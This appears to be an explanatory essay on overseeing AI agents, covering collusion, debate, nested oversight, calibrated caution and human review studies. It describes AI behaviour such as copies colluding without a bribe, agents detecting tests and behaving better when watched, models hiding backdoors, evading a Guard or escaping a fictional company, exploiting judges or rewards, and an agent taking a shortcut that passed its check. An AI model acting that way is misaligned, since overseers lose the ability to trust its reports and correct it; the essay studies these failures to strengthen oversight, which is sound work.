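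Tirole's model also shows why a supervisor without a salary isn't automatically safe. A supervisor on a fixed wage tells the truth only because he gains nothing by lying, so a small favour is enough to change his report. An indifferent AI supervisor would be just as easy to sway. It needs a tendency to report problems, which its developer has to train and its owner has to test.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history, is more optimistic in his essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (January 2025). He argues that copying eases the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting people who work for you to pursue your aims instead of their own. He imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive whose copies replace the company's middle managers and oversee its products, code and dealings with customers. All the copies would pursue a single plan, so no supervisor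 would have separate loyalties.

Copying would remove conflicts among the copies, but it wouldn't give them the aim the owners want. In Tirole's factory, the worker has to bribe the supervisor to keep quiet because the two have separate interests. If the worker and the supervisor are copies with the same unwanted aim, they don't need a bribe and may not even need to communicate. None of the usual defences against bribery would help, since there would be no deal to detect or disrupt.

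Tirole's prediction about rules therefore matters more for AI supervisors than his account of bribes. He predicts that organisations will respond to coalitions by relying on impersonal rules and giving middle levels less discretion than they could in principle use. A fixed rule, such as holding every change of bank details, works equally well whether the supervisor is dishonest, indifferent or mistaken.

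### What gets lost between layers

Information can also be lost without dishonesty. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that this loss limits how large firms can grow. He measured control by the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction is α at every handover and the losses accumulate, a hierarchy with *n* levels carries out α^(*n*−1) of what the top manager intended. If α is 90 per cent, a firm with five levels, including the top manager and the workers, has four handovers and carries out 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent, of those intentions.

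Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories, arguments and drawings along a chain. A drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people redrew it in turn, each copying the previous version. The participants often believed they had left out nothing important. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes a 2014 review which found that virtually every later experiment of this type confirmed the pattern.

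The loss affects reports going up as well as instructions going down. Williamson adds that a fully occupied top manager can take in news from a new department only by giving up detail about the old ones. He took as his starting point a lecture by the economist Kenneth Boulding, who said that the leaders of large, authoritarian organisations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

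AI supervisors should pass instructions down better than people do, because every agent in the hotel company can receive the owner's exact words instead of a supervisor's restatement. Williamson assumed that losses accumulate from layer to layer, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend that assumption by arguing that no amount of monitoring could make a copy more faithful than its original. That is true, but it matters much less when the agent at the bottom can consult the original. Agents may still read the same words differently, or miss what the owner left unsaid, but those errors needn't grow with every layer.

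AI supervisors may also allow for fewer layers. If each supervisor can handle only five subordinates, an organisation with 30,000 worker agents needs seven handovers. If each handover preserves 90 per cent of the intent it receives, about 48 per cent of the original reaches the workers. With 200 subordinates per supervisor, the organisation needs only two handovers, which preserve 81 per cent. But a supervisor with 200 subordinates may control each of them less well. If each handover in the flatter organisation preserves less than about 69 per cent, it loses more than the taller one does at 90 per cent. Patel's copies would be most useful here, since a firm could add copies until each had only a few agents to watch, and all the copies would work from the same instructions.

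Upward reporting is harder to preserve, because people can read only a tiny part of the reports, as at Anthropic. The unread records still exist, which is an improvement on a foreman's memory, but people depend on AI systems to choose which records they see. Adding AI copies at the lower levels doesn't help, because they produce more reports for the same few people at the top.

Some economists dispute that extra layers reduce control. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that the effect depends on how supervision works. In their model, if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring their work, the number of layers doesn't limit the firm's size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this claim, saying it needs bold extra assumptions and that other economists have refuted it mathematically.

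Whoever is right about firm size, the condition matters for AI agents. A company can record everything its agents do and decide afterwards what to inspect, so the agents get no sign of which work will be inspected. But an agent might infer from a task's contents that the task is a test, and behave better than usual. This would undermine both the inspection of workers and the testing of supervisors.

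Williamson asked how much control a firm of a given size loses. In their 2015 article, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further and simulate how the quality of communication changes over time. They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment and without a formal hierarchy. By "uncontrollable" they mean that those in charge have too little relevant information to diagnose what is wrong, and so can't fix it.

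That is close to what critics of delegated supervision fear, but there is little evidence for it. The simulation makes the conjecture plausible within one model, and because the conjecture says only "eventually", it can't be proved false by any particular date. The definition is more useful than the prediction because it gives a firm something to check. If an AI supervisor reported that all was well while payments were going astray, the hotel company could ask whether anyone there would have the records, access and skill to find out why.

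### Shared blind spots

A supervisor can be honest, close to the work and answerable to the owner, and still miss a forgery because it has the same weakness as the worker. Suppose a share *r* of the worker's errors is invisible to both of them, and the supervisor misses a share *m* of the rest. Then:

total miss rate = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *m*

If 30 per cent of the errors are invisible to both and the supervisor misses 10 per cent of the others, the total missed is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37 per cent. If a second supervisor built on the same model errs independently on the visible errors, only 1 per cent of those get past both supervisors, but the total falls only to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 30.7 per cent. Adding more copies cannot bring it below 30 per cent. The 30.7 per cent figure is probably too low, because copies of one model will tend to miss the same visible errors too.

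A supervisor from another developer may have different weaknesses. The table extends the example with invented figures to show how much this could matter. In every row, whether a supervisor misses an error it can detect is independent of whether the others miss it.

| Supervisors | Errors invisible to every supervisor | Share of visible errors each one misses | Total miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
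| One, same model as the worker | 30% | 10% | 37% |
| Two, same model as the worker | 30% | 10% | 30.7% |
| One, different developer | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| One, different developer, less capable | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| One of each, equally capable | 10% | 10% | 12.7% |

The less capable supervisor misses three times as many of the errors it could detect, yet does no worse overall than the supervisor that shares the worker's model. In the last row, the supervisor from the other developer can detect two thirds of the errors the first cannot, so adding it helps far more than adding a copy of the first.

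This complicates one of Ray's findings. In his model, matching the best supervisors with the best worker agents is efficient because their abilities complement each other. A firm that did this might well use the same leading model for both jobs, which would make *r* as large as possible. Patel's firm has the same problem, because its uniform copies preserve instructions but also reproduce every mistake that the original fails to recognise. Buying from a second developer is a better precaution, but models from different developers can still make the same mistakes.

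Shared blind spots also make a supervisor's test results look better than they should. Suppose the hotel company builds its test from forgeries that the AI supervisor or a similar system has caught before. These all come from the visible 70 per cent, so the company measures a miss rate of about 10 per cent when the true rate is 37 per cent. Planting the AI's own past mistakes, as Yin and colleagues suggest for testing human reviewers, has the same weakness if an AI system found them. The test needs errors from other sources, such as suppliers' complaints, bank investigations, and forgeries by people who set out to fool the system.

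People share blind spots too. Two accountants who learned from the same manuals may accept the same well-made forgery. A person still seems likely to share fewer blind spots with the agent than another copy would. But the hotel company loses this advantage if its finance manager sees only the payments that the AI supervisor holds. To keep it, someone would also have to examine some of the payments the supervisor passed.

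## Methods for checking AI supervisors with limited human effort

The finance manager can't read everything the AI supervisor approves, and she has good reason not to trust its approvals without checking. Researchers have proposed several ways to make a few hours of human judgement cover much more AI work. She could judge a debate between two AI systems, rate work with an AI assistant's help, or rely on a supervisor that an older, trusted system has checked. She could also set a limit on the rate of harm and use software to stay within it, or audit a sample of the work the supervisor approved. Some of these methods are mainly for developers who train supervisors, but a firm that buys a supervisor can use others itself.

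### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Suppose one system argues that an invoice with new bank details is genuine and points to an email in which the supplier confirms the change. Its opponent replies that the sender's address differs by one letter from the address on earlier emails. The finance manager judging the debate may only need to compare the two addresses rather than investigate the supplier.

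Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Each debater is rewarded only for winning, so it has a reason to expose its opponent's false statements. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving et al. say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, honesty is the best strategy, and people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

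They support the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need. A judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE by watching a debate. A computer can solve the problems in this class with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time.

One example is counting prime numbers. Alice says how many primes there are below a billion, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 splits they reach a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

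*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits of information, 20 to find the step and three to check it. Human effort would therefore hardly grow with the size of the work. But both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

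### When nobody can find the lie

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. In tests with human debaters and judges, described in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives another example that uses prime numbers. Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows she is wrong. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which without factoring the number, a problem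 so hard that widely used encryption relies on its difficulty.

Their solution changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question small enough for a person to judge.

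Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more if the error is larger. She also does better if Bob thought her original answer was likely to be true. Bob no longer has to find the lie. If one of five claims is false and nobody can tell which, he can give each an 80 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, so he will be wrong by only 20 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error falls to about 4 points.

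The protocol has two guarantees. An honest prover can win if she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about those claims do not make the conclusion much less certain. An honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can, on average, stop a dishonest prover from profiting, even if she obfuscates. However, in the proof of this second guarantee, the computing power the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so the prover has to split her argument into only a few parts at a time.

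The finding that most studies support a drug is stable if two thirds of them do, because a few flawed studies wouldn't change the majority. An argument with fifty steps that must all be right is much less stable. Small doubts about each step add up, so Bob can defeat the argument even when it is correct. The protocol therefore rejects some good work for the sake of safety, as a cautious human reviewer would.

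The proofs themselves also need checking. The July 2026 revision of the 2025 paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

### Debates before real judges

Any version of debate ends with a judgement, and the proofs don't show how often people judge correctly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

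Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, where guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3 per cent, but it takes more human time.

Debaters may also win for the wrong reasons. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding its case or using jargon. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it accused the right person. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect.

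The order of speakers mattered more. People were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. A firm could reduce this problem by showing each debate to two people, with the speakers in opposite orders, though this would take twice as much human time. People who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the others. That doesn't prove that telling people to look for physical evidence would help, but it would be easy to try.

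Human judges are expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict their verdicts and letting it decide most debates. The judge would then usually be an AI system, and the evidence on whether debate helps AI judges is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

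Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a partial explanation. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems with known answers. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and also played a critic, who agreed or disagreed with it. The weaker model was the judge. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the judge did less checking when there was a critic.

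In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement. The hotel company could therefore skip the full debate and have a second model criticise each decision to clear a large payment. It should first test whether the critic spots bad payments that the supervisor misses, because five pairs are too few to establish a general rule and invoices, unlike programming problems, don't come with known answers.

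Carro and colleagues describe one 2026 study in which training with debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in their reward, and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) lists four things a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained this way: the system has become good at debate, success at debate means that it is mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The last condition could hold for routine refunds but not for a payment large enough to bankrupt the company.

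### Recursive reward modelling

Developers often train AI systems by having people compare outputs. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. This method stops working when people can't tell which output is better. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling* in 2018 to address this. People first train AI assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to help them judge harder tasks.

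The developer of a payment supervisor might start with an assistant that compares letterheads, since people can easily check its work. With its help, the developer could train a second assistant that summarises a supplier's history, and then use both to help people rate the supervisor's decisions. People give the ratings at every stage, but by the end their ratings depend heavily on what the assistants have shown them.

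An early mistake can therefore spread. If the letterhead assistant overlooks one kind of forgery, people will give good ratings to a supervisor that lets such forgeries through, and training will reinforce the failure. The assistant and the supervisor will then miss the same forgeries, and their agreement will make the failure harder to notice. If each of five stages made 5 per cent of the remaining correct judgements wrong, and no later stage corrected any, about 77 per cent would still be correct. Later stages might catch some of the mistakes, but the developer can't count on that without testing each assistant on cases whose answers people know without its help.

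There is some evidence that individual stages can work. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though some of the critiques described flaws that didn't exist. One of those studies also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. Recursive reward modelling works only if the assistants improve faster than the work becomes harder to judge, and testing a single round of help can't show whether they would over many rounds. Barnes and Christiano thought that obfuscated arguments might also limit iterated amplification, a closely related method in which people and AI assistants break hard questions into easier ones.

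### Nested oversight

A firm that trusts an older AI model after years of use might have it check a slightly more capable one. If the newer model passes, it can check the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this *nested scalable oversight* and estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

They treat supervision as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to evade it. They measure skill with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is:

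1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

If Houdini's rating in the game is 400 points higher, the Guard should win about one game in 11. Each model has separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini, plus a general rating based on people's votes comparing chatbots' answers. The researchers then estimate how skill in each game changes with general ability. They expect skill to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise, then level off when extra ability no longer helps.

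A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Four steps with a 90 per cent chance each would all succeed about 66 per cent of the time. Smaller steps make each contest easier but add chances to fail, so the researchers calculate the best number of steps for each game. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general rating between the first Guard and the final Houdini.

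| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after an argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7 per cent is weak evidence that nested debate works at this gap, because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50 per cent of the time. Debate scores much higher than the other games, but the scores aren't directly comparable, since a random Guard would almost never win those games. None of the estimates would justify leaving a chain of AI supervisors to look after the hotel company's money.

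More encouragingly, how much general ability helps each side depends on the design of the task. In debate, it helped the judge but gave the debaters no advantage. In the task of hiding flaws in code, it helped Houdini much more than the Guard, mainly because abler models produced more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. A developer could use results like these to choose tasks in which supervisors gain most from becoming more capable.

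The percentages are projections from fitted curves, since Engels and colleagues tested single contests and didn't build a chain. They told models to misbehave, and a model that misbehaves on its own may act differently. Newer models might also produce different curves. The calculation treats each step as independent of the others, but if a trusted model missed a flaw in its successor, the successor might well pass the same flaw on.

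The risk accumulates with each new generation of supervisors. If each generation had a 5 per cent chance of permanently escaping supervision, the chance that people were still in control would fall to half after about 13 or 14 generations. People would need to test new supervisors directly from time to time, because otherwise human judgement would be applied only at the start of the chain.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

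Debate and nested oversight try to make supervisors' judgements reliable. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead assume that the supervisors are imperfect and adjust how much caution to apply to their warnings. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, has a worker agent propose several actions, one of which is a safe option such as holding a payment. Several AI supervisors score each action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the safe option's scores, and the system chooses the action with the highest value of:

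usefulness − caution × penalty

Suppose paying an invoice now has a usefulness of 0.9 and holding it has a usefulness of 0.2. Three supervisors each give holding a suspicion score of 0.1, and they give paying scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The penalty for paying is the sum of the differences between each supervisor's two scores, which is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0, or 0.9. At a caution level of 0.5, the value of paying is 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9), or 0.45. This is more than the 0.2 for holding, so the system pays. At a caution level of 1, the value of paying falls to 0, so the system holds the invoice.

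The calibration step sets the caution level from experience. The firm chooses a target, such as harm in no more than 5 per cent of actions. After each action, the system changes the caution level by:

step size × (harm − target)

Harm is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. With a step size of 0.3, each harmful action raises caution by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful action, so the rate of harm settles at no more than about one in 20.

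Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm cannot exceed the target by more than a fixed amount divided by the number of actions. The largest possible excess therefore shrinks as the system takes more actions, even if an opponent chooses the cases. The proof assumes that the safe option is always harmless, that the supervisors score every other option at least slightly differently from it, and that the system learns after each action whether that action did harm. Random errors or limited delays in that information weaken the guarantee only gradually.

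The guarantee applies even when the supervisors are poor. If they can barely tell a forged invoice from a real one, the system becomes more cautious until it holds almost everything. This would protect the company from harm, but the company would lose much of the work it wanted from its agents. The penalty also counts any difference from the safe option, so the system can reject an action that the supervisors consider better than holding.

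In a test on 300 real software problems, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent offered three solutions to each. It had a 50 per cent chance of receiving secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each solution, and each copy saw only four randomly chosen files from the project.

| Setting | Chose a solution with a planted flaw | Solved the problem |
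|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe option | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No supervision | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of harm close to each target. With a target of 5 per cent, however, the agent solved only about a seventh of the extra problems that it solved without supervision. Some of the unsupervised solutions contained planted flaws, so the comparison overstates the loss. In a text-based adventure game, by contrast, a target of 15 per cent reduced the share of ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward.

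The researchers knew which solutions contained flaws, whereas a hotel company may not find out that a payment was fraudulent. If nobody notices, the system records the payment as harmless and becomes less cautious. A firm that discovers only half of its harmful payments could appear to meet a 5 per cent target when the real rate was about 10 per cent. People still have to choose the target and the safe option, and find out which actions did harm.

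The guarantee also covers an average over many actions. A company could keep harmful payments below one in 1,000 and still lose all its money in a single transfer. The method becomes more cautious only after a harmful action, so the added caution can't prevent the first disaster. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring for those separately.

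### Auditing the supervisor

The simplest way to check an AI supervisor is for a human auditor to review a random sample of the items it cleared. If 1 per cent of the cleared items were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. An auditor who finds no harmful items in such a sample can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

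For low rates, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean checks. The table gives the time each audit would take at three minutes per item.

| Clean checks | Upper limit on the error rate | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15,000 hours |

These limits apply however many items the supervisor has cleared, so a firm can audit millions of decisions with the same 300 checks. They assume that the auditor recognises every error. If she recognises only half, the limit after 300 clean checks is about 2 per cent. If she recognises every error and finds one in 300 checks, the limit is about 1.6 per cent.

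A low error rate among cleared items doesn't mean that the supervisor catches most harmful ones. In the earlier example, it held 8 of 10 harmful payments and cleared 893 payments, including the other two. An audit of 300 cleared payments would miss both about 44 per cent of the time. If there were seven harmful payments among the 893, the supervisor would be missing nearly half of all harmful payments, but the sample would still have a more than 5 per cent chance of containing none of them. To measure the miss rate directly, the company has to plant known forgeries. If it plants 300 and the supervisor catches them all, the miss rate for forgeries of that kind is probably below 1 per cent.

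Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. At 893 cleared payments a month, the hotel company would need 28 years to reach 300,000, even if someone checked every one. The developer would have replaced the supervisor many times by then, and an old version's record is limited evidence about a new one. Engels and colleagues note that American safety standards limit aircraft fatality rates to one in 100,000 per hour and reactor core damage to one in 10,000 per year. These standards are far stricter than anything a few hundred clean checks could establish, though rates per hour or per year aren't directly comparable with errors per payment.

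Combining safeguards can reduce the number of checks needed. If two safeguards each catch all of 300 planted forgeries, each probably stops at least 99 per cent of forgeries of that kind. Together they would let through at most one in 10,000, but only if they fail independently, which testing each one alone can't show.

Planted forgeries also have little value if the supervisor recognises them and checks them more carefully than real invoices. It could catch all 300 in the test and still miss a fifth of real forgeries, and planting more would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure. Auditing a random sample of real decisions after the supervisor has made them avoids this problem, because the supervisor can't tell which ones will be checked. However, an audit finds only errors that the auditor can recognise, and only after they have happened.

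A supervisor that fails only on transfers above $1 million would pass any audit of a year in which nobody requested such a transfer. The company can guard against that case with a transfer limit at the bank that only the finance manager can lift.

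## Studies of people who supervise AI

Auditing an AI supervisor requires a person who can recognise errors. The calculations so far have assumed that she recognises all of them or half of them, but researchers have begun to measure the share that people recognise. In two experiments from 2026, people checking the work of AI agents missed 46 per cent of the errors that had not been flagged for them in one experiment and 61 per cent in the other. A firm should compare an AI supervisor with reviewers like these rather than with an ideal reviewer.

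### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and omission. The hotel company's finance manager makes an error of commission if she pays a forged invoice because the AI supervisor called it genuine. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks the forgery because the supervisor didn't flag it.

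Much of the evidence comes from medicine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions (the review gives a factor of ten, presumably in the odds). Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists accept wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when the advice is harder to check. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

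But these results may not apply to people doing their own jobs. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on work like their own. The few studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it.

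Experiments on paid strangers probably exaggerate how readily a finance manager would defer to an AI system. But her situation can become similar to theirs if she is on her 300th invoice of the afternoon and nobody will ask how carefully she read it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the size of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

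### Reviewing an agent's work

Reviewing an agent's work is harder than judging one piece of advice, because the error may lie in any of the agent's steps. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check that participants had to run in two others. In the last two it had a *silent defect*: it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. All participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

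Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory test, so laziness doesn't explain why they missed the defect. But much of that checking could not have exposed it. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not. In 23 cases, people made only general checks like those last two. In five others, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

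After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed, then did three more. The table shows how far they got with the silent defects in each round.

| Stage | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
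| Fixed it | 27.8% | 51.4% |

After the feedback, people checked no more often, but they recognised far more of the mistakes they came across. Practice may explain some of the improvement. A firm could not easily give its reviewers the same feedback, because it would first have to know which mistakes they had missed.

People also seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the code had failed the check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it only hints that a single success can restore complacency.

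Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested several displays meant to help people supervise an agent. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and lists its steps alongside screenshots. In the first study, people used it to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

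The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. People spotted 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a cited explanation, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to differences in task difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

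In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display and compared it with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers report differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large).

| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' *g* |
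|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence (out of 7) when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The study is too small to show whether the new display made people more accurate, since the 95 per cent interval for that effect runs from −0.52 to 0.94. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, of which they wrongly rejected two with the original display and none with the new one. The new display also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

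One reason may be that the new display showed a green tick whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong. An AI supervisor's summary could mislead a finance manager in the same way, by repeating the payment agent's claims in a tidier form.

Neither experiment gives a miss rate that a firm could use directly. In the experiments, half or more of the outputs contained errors, whereas only 1 per cent of the hotel company's payments in the earlier example were harmful. People who see errors that rarely may check less carefully. On the other hand, nobody in the experiments stood to lose money, which may have made participants less careful than a firm's staff would be. One of the programmers told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that he or she would check more if the stakes were high.

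Professional developers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied 17 people who oversee coding agents at work. Some trusted the agent's plan to show what it would do, or assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests. Twelve of the 17 worked for one company, and most of the tasks they delegated were fairly small.

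### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at the underlying work if an AI system does it for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. The researchers compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

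The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before the change (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after it (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

However, nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres between the two periods. The study counts only the growths doctors found, so it can't show how many they missed. Three months is also too short to tell whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months, then have everyone work without it. The review found no other study with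 direct evidence of lost skill, so this early warning still needs confirmation.

It also concerns doctors doing the work themselves rather than catching an AI system's mistakes. The two abilities overlap, because a doctor can notice a growth that the AI missed only if she could have found it unaided. The hotel company would need the same kind of skill if its AI supervisor failed one night and the finance manager had to check the invoices herself.

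### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

In experiments, researchers plant errors and know where they are, but a supervisor in real work may not know what kind of error to look for. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The scientists turned ordinary laboratory work into repeatable tasks, ran the agents on them, and then examined the results and logs.

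In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small lamp on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent's answer fell within the range the test allowed, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they checked its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

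A supervisor who checked only the answer would have passed it, however careful she was. She would also have misjudged the agent, because the same shortcut would fail on the next group of flies if the chosen fly happened to be unusually fast.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, did a quick check by plotting the positions of the two front legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they didn't, something had gone wrong before the agent applied any labels.

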